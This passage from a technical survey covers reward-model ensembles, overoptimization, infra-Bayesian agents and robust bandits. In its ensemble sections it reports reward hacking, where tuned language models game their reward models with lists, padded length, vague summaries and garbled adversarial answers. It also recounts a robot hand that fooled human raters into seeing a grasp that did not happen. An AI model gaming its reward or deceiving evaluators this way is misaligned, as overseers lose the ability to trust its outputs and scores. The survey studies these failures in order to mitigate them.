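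They suggest two better approaches. The first is to have people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculate the correlation between those scores and the proxy, and use the lower end of a confidence interval. If 100 independent scores gave a correlation of 0.6, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, so a cautious designer would use 0.46. But a sample of that size would miss an event that happens once in 10,000 pairs about 99% of the time. If the event is disastrous enough, the true correlation could be far below the interval.

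The other approach applies minimax regret to *r* itself. For each correlation, the designer would calculate the best worst-case return that any policy could achieve, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall from these returns is smallest. Liu and colleagues haven't tested this. The choice of policy would depend less on a single guess about *r*, but no value of *r* limits how bad a pair can be if the reference policy never produces it.

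## Ensembles of reward models and the errors they share

An admissible set can also be a handful of reward models, which are networks that developers of language models often train on human judgements to score answers. A developer who doesn't trust any single reward model can train several and use the lowest score each answer gets. Far-fetched members are less of a worry here, because each network has learned to fit real judgements. But networks trained on the same judgements may make the same mistakes.

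### Tuning a language model too far

To build a reward model, a developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a network to predict their choices by scoring each answer. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, many small updates to the language model make high-scoring answers more common. With either method, the answers usually improve at first. With enough optimization, they get worse by a better measure of quality even as the reward model's scores keep rising, a problem called overoptimization.

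Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying people to judge every answer. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its preferences supplied the training data for smaller proxy reward models, and its scores showed what happened when a language model optimized each proxy. If *d* is the square root of the relative entropy between the tuned and the original language model, the change in gold score roughly followed

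*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each method. The first formula peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so their scores stayed reliable for longer. In more recent experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data.

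If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and it keeps doing so well past the point where extra length helps.

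### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of scoring an answer with several reward models: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. If *r* is a member's score, the formula is

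−*θ* ln(average of e^(−*r*/*θ*)).

This score has the same form as the robust central bank's, with reward models in place of economic outcomes. It approaches the mean when *θ* is large and the lowest score when *θ* is near zero. For fairly large *θ*, it is approximately the mean minus 1/(2*θ*) times the variance.

The reward models in an ensemble need a common scale, as the town's value functions did. Standard training fixes only the differences between a model's scores for answers to the same question, so all of those scores can shift by any constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) point out that this makes the lowest score across the ensemble meaningless, and they changed the training to keep each pair of scores centred near zero.

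As with any admissible set, the guarantee holds if at least one member doesn't overrate the answer the optimizer picks. But the combined score is a single fixed function of the answer, so unlike the set behind a quantilizer, it gives the optimizer no reason to spread its choices. If every member overrates the same kind of answer, a strong optimizer may produce that kind every time.

### An early success

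Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, differing only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer. The gold standard was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, while most of the proxies had 44 million. In some runs the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

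With best-of-*n* sampling, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers per question. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Even so, the three rules' final answers were similarly good with noisy labels. The gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the lowest score and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

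Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on relative entropy, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four helped, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

Maximizing the mean led the language model towards answers that some members overrated and others didn't, and the cautious rules helped by discouraging such answers. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the language model maximized the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

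### Varied pretraining and varied fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from humans instead of a gold model and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each network five times for each task. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble combines five from the same run.

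The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and those from other runs gave them 2.35. Measured against the models from other runs, the models that shared its pretraining repeated about half of its overestimate.

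Varied pretraining also helped in reinforcement learning. The next table gives the scores that a larger reward model assigned to a chat assistant tuned against the smallest reward models. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. A smaller weight on the relative entropy penalty allows more optimization.

| Weight on relative entropy | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
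| 0.1 | **1.43** | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | **1.50** | **1.75** |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three columns end in a decline, but the pretrain ensemble peaks higher and loses much less. Bigger reward models showed less overoptimization on this test. However, the larger model used to score the answers was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. Scoring the answers with Google's PaLM 2 instead, which hadn't been trained on that data, revealed more reward hacking.

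Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than taking the mean. When the largest reward models were used to select the best of 64 summaries, those chosen by a pretrain ensemble beat the untuned model's summaries 90.0% of the time with the mean and 88.3% with the lowest score, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only with the smallest reward models, where random variation between members may matter more.

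### Mistakes that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the language model learned from training against the whole ensemble. The chat assistant wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Training against individual members produced similar patterns, and combining the members didn't prevent them.

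A small example shows why no scoring rule could have done so. Suppose five reward models score two answers, a short one with a true value of 7 and a long one with a true value of 6. At first the models' errors are unrelated. Then all five develop the same error and add 2 points to long answers.

| | Short answer (true value 7) | Long answer (true value 6), unrelated errors | Long answer (true value 6), common error added |
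|---|---|---|---|
| The five scores | 7, 8, 6, 8, 6 | 8, 5, 6, 6, 5 | 10, 7, 8, 8, 7 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 5 | 7 |

When the errors are unrelated, the first reward model alone would choose the long answer, but all three rules correctly choose the short one. The shared error raises every rule's score for the long answer by exactly 2, so all three choose it. Hahami and colleagues' general formula also raises that score by 2 for any *θ*, because adding a constant to every model's score adds the same constant to the result.

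The convex hull of the ensemble contains its members and all their mixtures. Before the shared error is introduced, the hull's range of scores for the long answer includes the true value of 6. Afterwards, every member and mixture scores that answer at 7 or more, so the true values lie outside the hull and the guarantee of at least 7 is false.

Nothing makes the members of an ensemble disagree about cases the data don't cover, unlike the robot's candidate weights for lava, which did disagree. The preference data contained little information about lists, but the reward models still came to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

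### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

The five scores of 10, 7, 8, 8 and 7 would be the same if the long answer were really worth 8 and the members had no common error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that adding any amount to an answer's true value and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore can't show how large the shared error is, and a penalty on disagreement does not remove it.

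They also calculate how much averaging helps when errors partly overlap. If each of *J* members has errors with variance *σ*² and the average correlation between members is *ρ*, the variance of the mean error is

*σ*²(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)/*J*.

This makes the ensemble equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent members. In one of their tests on real reward models, four members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

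Measuring the error that all the members share requires an outside standard. A stronger reward model is a doubtful standard, because its own errors look just like shared errors of the ensemble. Two outside judges would solve this if their errors were independent. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, the correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Mathematics also allows a direct check of the answer, which open-ended questions usually don't.

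Independent errors can also do harm if the optimizer searches widely. Suppose each of five reward models overrates half of all answers, independently of the others. All five overrate only one answer in 32, but a search through 12,500 answers would still find about 390 of these. With ten reward models, it would find about 12. Adding members therefore protects against independent errors, though a large enough increase in the search can cancel this benefit.

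### Worst-case scores and adversarial training since 2025

Recent evidence doesn't show that choosing answers by their lowest score works better than simpler rules. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in mathematics, and used five reward models to choose among them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Choosing by the lowest score gave 10.8%, or one more problem, as did penalising disagreement between the reward models. Using all five reward models was better than using one by 2.8 percentage points on average. The language model rarely solved the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

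*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data did more reward hacking when they continued training on fresh answers. In that second stage, they maximized an ensemble's mean score and soon found answers that only some members overrated. Using the ensemble's lowest score instead might have caught these particular answers. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism undervalues good policies, so training excludes them.

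Another approach is to find a reward model's mistakes and correct them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scored high and a second reward model scored very low. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 such answers to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attacks stopped working, and reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

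Their experiments also suggest that disagreement between reward models is informative mainly on adversarial answers. On ordinary answers, the gap between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05), so penalizing it may mostly add noise. On the adversarial answers the correlation was −0.70, so a large gap was a sign of a bad answer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models were harder to exploit. Language models tuned against them drifted less from the original model and gave answers that a language model judge preferred.

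Adversarial training moves the members of the set closer to the true values, whereas a scoring rule only chooses among them. But Bukharin and colleagues' search depends on the second reward model giving a low score. If both reward models overrate long answers, the search won't target those answers, so retraining won't correct the error.

### What more variety can repair

Pretraining each ensemble member separately helps with errors that arise by chance in one run. Because pretraining is expensive, many developers build ensembles in cheaper ways. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, such as giving one shared network several output layers or training small add-on modules for each member. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members which share more of their network will also share more of their errors, so these cheaper ensembles probably offer less protection.

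Even completely separate networks will learn the same mistake if it is in the human judgements. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Any reward model that accurately predicted those judgements would have rewarded the trick. Neither their experiments nor those of Coste and colleagues can measure this kind of error, because the gold model supplies both the labels and the final scores.

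New human judgements can correct errors that appear only when the language model starts writing new kinds of answer. People who compared the new answers would probably notice, for example, that half of them had turned into lists. Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the developer collects new preferences and retrains the reward model at *k* equally spaced stages, the final gold score rises by *βd* ln *k*, assuming that *α* and *β* stay the same and the distances add up. But if people can't see what is wrong with an answer, as with the robot hand, every new round of judgements will contain the same error.

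## Infra-Bayesian agents: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Every reward model in an ensemble gives a definite score to every answer, including kinds of answer its training data barely covered. A hypothesis could instead cover only what the agent has grounds to predict and leave the rest open. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, built a theory of learning agents on such hypotheses and published it in 2020 as infra-Bayesianism. They now recommend a newer introduction, Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025).

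### A learner that is surest just before it is wrong

The first post of the series, Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), begins with a Bayesian who watches a coin. The learner assumes that the tosses are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, and at first treats every bias as equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

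(*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate approaches it. If heads and tails alternate, the assumption is wrong, but the estimate still settles at one half, which is a reasonable approximation. Now suppose the outcomes come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on.

| Run that has just ended | Heads and tails so far | Learner's probability of the same outcome again | What comes next |
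|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 and 0 | 67% | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 and 2 | 60% | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 and 2 | 67% | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 and 10 | 65% | 16 heads |

The learner is most confident in an outcome just before a run of that outcome ends. In the longer runs, it then needs about a third of the next run to start favouring the right side. The forecast never settles, and each spell of error lasts about twice as long as the one before. Someone who always bet on the learner's favourite would still win about two thirds of the tosses, but an opponent who offered bets only at the start of each run would win every time.

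Berk's result, that a Bayesian with only wrong hypotheses usually settles on the nearest one, doesn't help here because the data have no stable long-run pattern. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that the known guarantees for misspecified Bayesians assume such stability, and that realistic environments don't have it.

### Why an agent can't model its whole world

Adding the doubling runs to the learner's hypotheses would fix this example but not the general problem, because some facts about the world will always be too complex for the agent to calculate.

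Kosoy's main argument is that no hypothesis a Bayesian agent holds can exactly match a world that contains the agent. The agent has to compute what each hypothesis predicts, so each hypothesis must require less computation than the agent as a whole. A world that contains the agent requires at least as much computation as the agent does. Kosoy says the agent therefore has a "dogmatic belief", because it is wrongly certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

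An agent also can't have an exact model of itself, because if it knew exactly what it was about to do, it might do the opposite. Two agents can't have exact models of each other either. If Bob had an exact model of a predictor that had an exact model of him, he would also have an exact model of himself.

This argument is easy to overstate. Size alone is no obstacle, since a program can print its own source code, and a short description can capture a very large but regular world. A learner can also sometimes test a hypothesis without calculating its predictions. A commenter on Gelb's post imagines a function that gives each network of points a number, which is either the size of the largest group in which all the points are linked or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to calculate in general. But in a network of 50 points with every possible link, the first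 is 50 and the second is 1, so querying the function once on that network shows which of the two it calculates.

Someone replying to the comment accepts this but says such cases are rare outside contrived examples. They consider it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

### Credal sets and Murphy

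An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set instead of a single distribution. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give this pattern a probability of one. Some of these distributions make the odd-numbered bits random, some make them all 1, and some make them follow a rule that no computer could calculate. The agent only has to know what the distributions have in common, so it doesn't have to list them.

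The agent then applies the max-min rule to the set. Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) gives the name Murphy to whatever picks the worst member. Suppose the agent can bet on any bit, winning 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It bets that the even bits are 0, which wins every time if the hypothesis is true. It does not bet on the odd bits, because Murphy can pick a sequence in which those bets lose.

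A Bayesian who knew nothing about the odd bits might give each a 50% chance of being 1. They would then take every bet, expecting to earn 0.05 each time. Taking a weighted average of the distributions in the credal set wouldn't avoid this, because the result is still a single distribution, with definite odds for every odd bit.

A single 1 among the even-numbered bits would still break the guarantee. But an agent can know that a world has one simple property even if the rest is far too complex for it to model.

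Leaving something out of a credal set also has a different effect from leaving it out of a set of value functions. In the example with three goods, no value function included good 3, so the optimizer treated it as worthless. When a credal set doesn't restrict an event, Murphy decides whether it happens, so the agent guards against it even though nobody predicted it. This works only if the agent's utility function counts the resulting harm. If the utility function is a poor proxy, Murphy minimizes the proxy regardless of the true values.

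### A bet against a predictor

Gelb uses a bet to show how much an agent can lose by relying on a single probability distribution. A predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions, A and B, to ask. Each answer independently has a 50% chance of being yes. The bettor can say yes, say no or decline. A right answer wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and what the bettor will say.

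Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question. He assumes that what he says doesn't influence the truth. Whichever question Omega asks, his distribution gives either yes or no a probability of at least 50%. He therefore expects to earn at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 by betting on the likelier answer, so he always bets.

However, Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His actual expected result per round is

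0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

If Bob notices that yes keeps losing and switches to no, Omega can predict the switch and choose its questions accordingly.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set fixes the same chances for the true answers but leaves Omega's choice of question to Murphy. If she plans to say yes to either question, the worst member of her set is as follows.

| True answers to A and B | Probability | Omega asks | Ingrid's result |
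|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | A | 1.1 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | B | −1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | A | −1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | A | −1 |

Ingrid's expected result is again −0.475, and every other pair of answers has a similar worst case. Betting only on A would be slightly worse, with an average loss of 0.5, because Murphy could have Omega ask A whenever her answer was wrong and B the rest of the time. Declining earns 0 under every member of the set, so she declines.

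Ingrid's caution depends on the odds. Murphy can't change the chances of a yes, so she is right about both questions a quarter of the time whatever Omega does. If a right answer paid 3.5, betting would guarantee 0.125 per round and she would accept. At the original odds, she gives up 0.05 per round if Omega picks its questions at random.

Her choice also depends on how much Omega can predict. If Ingrid could decide her answer by tossing a fair coin that Omega couldn't foresee, she would be right half the time on either question and earn 0.05 per round. But Kosoy and Appel don't assume that an agent has such a coin. Their agent follows a fixed rule, and any random number generator it uses counts as part of the environment, so a hypothesis can allow for a generator that is biased or that Omega can read. A quantilizer's guarantee, by contrast, assumes that nobody can foresee its random draw.

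Bob could also avoid the loss if he believed that his answer was connected with the truth. Gelb thinks that would be an odd causal structure for Bob to accept. It would be more natural for Bob to believe that Omega's question depends on what he plans to say, but he can't turn this belief into an exact model, because Omega's predictions already contain a model of him.

### Prior weights over credal sets

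An agent that guarded against everything at once would rarely do anything useful. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has many credal sets, each with a prior weight, as a Bayesian has many distributions. Kosoy describes the score of a plan as the weighted average of its worst cases:

score = *w*₁ × (lowest value in set 1) + *w*₂ × (lowest value in set 2) + …

For example, suppose the agent has two hypotheses, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

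| Plan | Worst case, hypothesis 1 | Worst case, hypothesis 2 | Weighted score | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 0 | **9.9** | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 6 | 1 | 5.95 | **1** |

A pure worst case over both hypotheses would select plan 2 because of a hypothesis with a weight of 1%. The weighted rule selects plan 1. Murphy can choose any distribution within each set but can't change the weights.

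This handles Svensson's complaint about improbable models more smoothly than Cohen and Hutter's threshold, which either keeps a model or drops it, because a hypothesis's influence shrinks in proportion to its weight. In the example, plan 2 would win only if it beat plan 1 by more than 396 points under hypothesis 2. If utilities are unbounded, a far-fetched hypothesis with large enough stakes can still determine which plan is chosen. Kosoy and Appel use bounded utilities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 1% can change a plan's score by at most 0.01.

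The weights bring back some reliance on the prior. Plan 1's score of 9.9 isn't guaranteed, because the plan may earn nothing if hypothesis 2 is true. The weights also don't apply to the individual distributions within a set. If a hypothesis that deserves a high weight includes one absurd distribution, Murphy can choose that distribution without any discount for its implausibility.

Ingrid could add a second hypothesis, that Omega picks its questions at random. Betting earns 0.05 under that hypothesis and −0.475 under her original one. She would bet once the new hypothesis had more than about 90% of the weight.

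The same calculation can be written with a single credal set, which contains every average formed by taking one distribution from each hypothesis and weighting them by the prior. The lowest expected value over this set equals the weighted score. The agent therefore still follows the max-min rule, but over a set in which each hypothesis's worst case counts only in proportion to its prior weight.

### Updating and the branches not taken

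The obvious way to handle new evidence, updating every distribution in a credal set by Bayes' rule and taking the worst case again, ignores how well each distribution predicted that evidence. If one distribution gave an observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, both stay in the set and are treated equally.

As in the update rule for infrafunctions, Kosoy and Appel therefore scale the distributions down instead of making their probabilities add up to one again. The probabilities in the first distribution now add up to 0.5, and those in the second to 0.01. But scaling alone makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent's plan is worth 0.8 from now on under the first distribution and 0.9 under the second. Scaling turns these values into 0.4 and 0.009, so the plan looks disastrous under the second distribution merely because that distribution predicted poorly.

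The calculation also needs the value the plan would have earned if the observation hadn't happened. Suppose that value is 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.7 under the second.

| Distribution | Scaled value from now on | Value in the other branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | **0.5** |
| Second | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693 | 0.702 |

The totals are the expected values the agent would have calculated for the plan at the start, and the first distribution is now the worst case.

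Informally, an infradistribution is a convex set whose members each pair a scaled probability distribution with a constant like those in the third column. For each member, the agent multiplies utilities by the scaled probabilities, sums the results and adds the constant. It then takes the lowest total over the set. A credal set is the special case in which no distribution is scaled and every constant is zero. The robust central bank's penalized score has the same form, with the penalty on each distribution as its constant.

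Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution as a rule that gives every payoff function a cautious expected value. Raising the payoffs can't lower this value, and the value of an average of payoff functions is at least the average of their values. The second property is the same concavity that defines infrafunctions, applied here to beliefs.

The constants can change what an agent does. In an example from the 2020 introduction, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the matching environment, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reversing environment, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

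| Plan | Matching environment | Reversing environment | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.5** |

Since the agent can't randomize, its best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to stick to its plan. If it also counts what it would have earned on tails, it gets the totals in the table and still says "tails".

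The agent therefore keeps to its plan without having to fix every action in advance. The drawback, as Kosoy notes, is that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. A Bayesian can update beliefs without knowing either.

### Making impossible worlds harmless

Kosoy and Appel also wanted a theory for agents that face accurate predictors. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise holds nothing. The agent can't model the predictor exactly, so its hypothesis lets Murphy choose the prediction. The agent is then guaranteed at least $1,000 if it takes both boxes, but could get nothing if it takes only the closed box.

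To change this, Kosoy and Appel add a fictional rule to the hypothesis. Under this rule, the agent receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if the prediction turns out to be false.

| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1 million | Infinite | **$1 million** |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks an infinite reward, so only correct predictions affect the agent's choice, and it takes the closed box. If the predictor is always right, the agent will never observe anything that contradicts the fiction that wrong predictions bring infinite reward. Far-fetched members of a set usually cause trouble by determining the worst case. With this trick, a designer who knows that something can't happen can keep it from determining the worst case by assigning it infinite reward.

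Kosoy says she first introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found that they could use an empty set of distributions instead to mark an event as impossible. The final post of Gelb's series, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), uses distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one.

The method can fail if nothing ever tests the prediction. Suppose the second box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the box full. Murphy can choose a predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both, and so leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing reveals the error. A small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction would solve this. An agent can get a similar effect by sometimes acting at random, though Kosoy finds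 that remedy "a little hacky".

### Is Murphy too pessimistic?

In the discussion of the 2020 introduction, one reader pointed out that in the worst case they might have a stroke within seconds, but they don't choose their policies for that case. Kosoy replied that an agent can learn a hypothesis that sets a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and Murphy can't exceed that limit. A hypothesis under which every plan ends equally badly doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses, because it lowers every plan's score by the same amount.

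Another reader worried that an agent might destroy resources to keep Murphy from using them. Appel answered that this depends on the weights. Suppose burning all the available energy scores 0.3 in any world, while acting normally scores 1 in an ordinary world and 0 in a world where a hostile force exploits spare energy. The agent then acts normally as long as the ordinary world has more than 30% of the weight. This seems a fair answer, but it means that whether the agent acts sensibly depends on the designer's prior.

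A third reader asked why the agent should plan for the worst case, since planning for the best case could solve the same prediction puzzles with a suitable change to the rewards. Kosoy answered that if an agent that plans for the worst case can learn its hypotheses, then in the long run it earns at least the worst-case value of any hypothesis that is true of its world. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee.

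The agent's caution might also extend to values. In a question posted in 2023, *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?*, Roger Dearnaley asks whether Murphy would choose the most pessimistic utility function that people might still have. If so, an agent might think it pointless to learn more about what people want. A small example suggests that this depends on what limits Murphy. Suppose one plan scores 10 under the first candidate function and 0 under the second, and another plan scores the reverse. Choosing either plan without asking people guarantees only 0. If asking lowers the score by 1 and people answer truthfully, asking first guarantees 9. If the hypothesis allows false answers, asking doesn't raise the guaranteed score, so the agent has no reason to ask.

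### Hypotheses too vague to use

A credal set can be so large that it gives the agent no guidance. One reader of the 2020 introduction imagined an agent that knows only that its world will always show a legal chess position. Whatever move the agent makes, Murphy can respond with a position where the agent is checkmated.

Appel replied that such hypotheses drop out of the weighted score, so more informative ones determine the decision. He compared two hypotheses about a coin. In the first, Murphy picks a bias at the start and has to keep it, so the agent can learn the bias and bet well. In the second, Murphy can change the bias before every toss, so past tosses give no information about future ones and no strategy helps. In 2020, he described the question of which hypotheses an agent can learn to act on as a large, unstudied problem.

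Even a loose limit on what Murphy can choose can be enough for an agent to act on. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't model individual cars and knows only that the main road has between a 5% and a 20% chance of being jammed. The main road takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, while a side street always takes 18. In the worst case, the main road takes 16 minutes on average, so the robot uses it. If the robot's hypothesis allowed every probability of a jam from 0% to 100%, the worst case would be 40 minutes and the robot would take the side street. Gelb's series includes a general version of this approach, in which an agent groups detailed states of the world into coarser ones and still has a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world.

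An agent can also have several hypotheses that differ in precision. In the example with bits, one hypothesis might leave the odd bits unspecified and another might include a pattern for them. Appel suggests that a sensible agent would occasionally bet on the odd bits and stop if it kept losing. It would gain if the pattern was real and lose little if it wasn't.

The mathematics has put many readers off. Kosoy and Appel warned from the start that the 2020 posts build one new concept on another and can't be read in one sitting. They later added a note that the notation is obsolete and the posts aren't designed for teaching. In response, Gelb's series uses only credal sets until its last part, so readers can follow most of the ideas without the scaled distributions and constants.

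It is harder to show that the extra mathematics leads to useful theorems. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi judged the general guarantees that anyone could then prove for infra-Bayesian learners to be "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory brought stronger ones closer.

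## Robust bandits: what can be proved when hypotheses are incomplete

Since 2023, Kosoy and two co-authors have proved stronger guarantees for one of the simplest learning problems, the multi-armed bandit. In this problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options without knowing each one's average reward. Researchers call each option an arm, after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines.

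In the standard bandit problem, each arm gives random rewards from a fixed distribution. The learner's regret after *N* rounds is *N* times the best arm's expected reward, minus the learner's expected total reward. Many algorithms take each arm's average reward so far, add a margin that is larger for arms with fewer trials, and play the arm with the highest sum. This optimism leads the learner to try neglected arms, and a poor arm's sum soon falls as the learner plays it. Regret then grows roughly as √*N*, and no algorithm can do much better. Over a hundred times as many rounds, regret grows about tenfold, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

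### A credal set for each arm

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, replaces each arm's distribution with a credal set. Every round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary who sees the choice picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner observes an outcome drawn from this distribution and earns a reward, a known function of the arm and the outcome. The adversary is Murphy again, standing for whatever the learner can't model. Later papers call these problems robust bandits.

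A hypothesis *h* assigns a credal set to every arm. An arm's guaranteed value under *h* is its lowest expected reward over that set, and *V*(*h*) is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. The learner has a class of hypotheses and doesn't know which is true. If *h*\* is the true one, the regret over *T* rounds is

*T* × *V*(*h*\*) − expected total reward.

The benchmark is therefore what someone could guarantee who knew the true hypothesis but not what the adversary would do.

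The delivery robot's main road takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, and its side street always takes 18. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the main road.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a jam | Main road, worst average | Side street | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 5% to 20% | 16 minutes | 18 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Heavy traffic | 50% to 70% | 31 minutes | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

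An optimistic robot starts by assuming light traffic, because that hypothesis offers the better guarantee. It takes the main road 50 times and drops the hypothesis if it meets 18 or more jams. If traffic is light, the chance that it wrongly drops the hypothesis is at most 0.6%, even if the probability of a jam changes daily within its range. If traffic is heavy, the chance that it keeps the hypothesis is at most 1.6%, and a full algorithm would keep checking. The test adds at most 13 minutes per trip on average, or 650 minutes in all, which is about four seconds per trip when spread over 10,000 trips.

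The robot can also beat its benchmark. If jams happen on only 5% of trips, the main road averages 11.5 minutes, well below the guaranteed 16.

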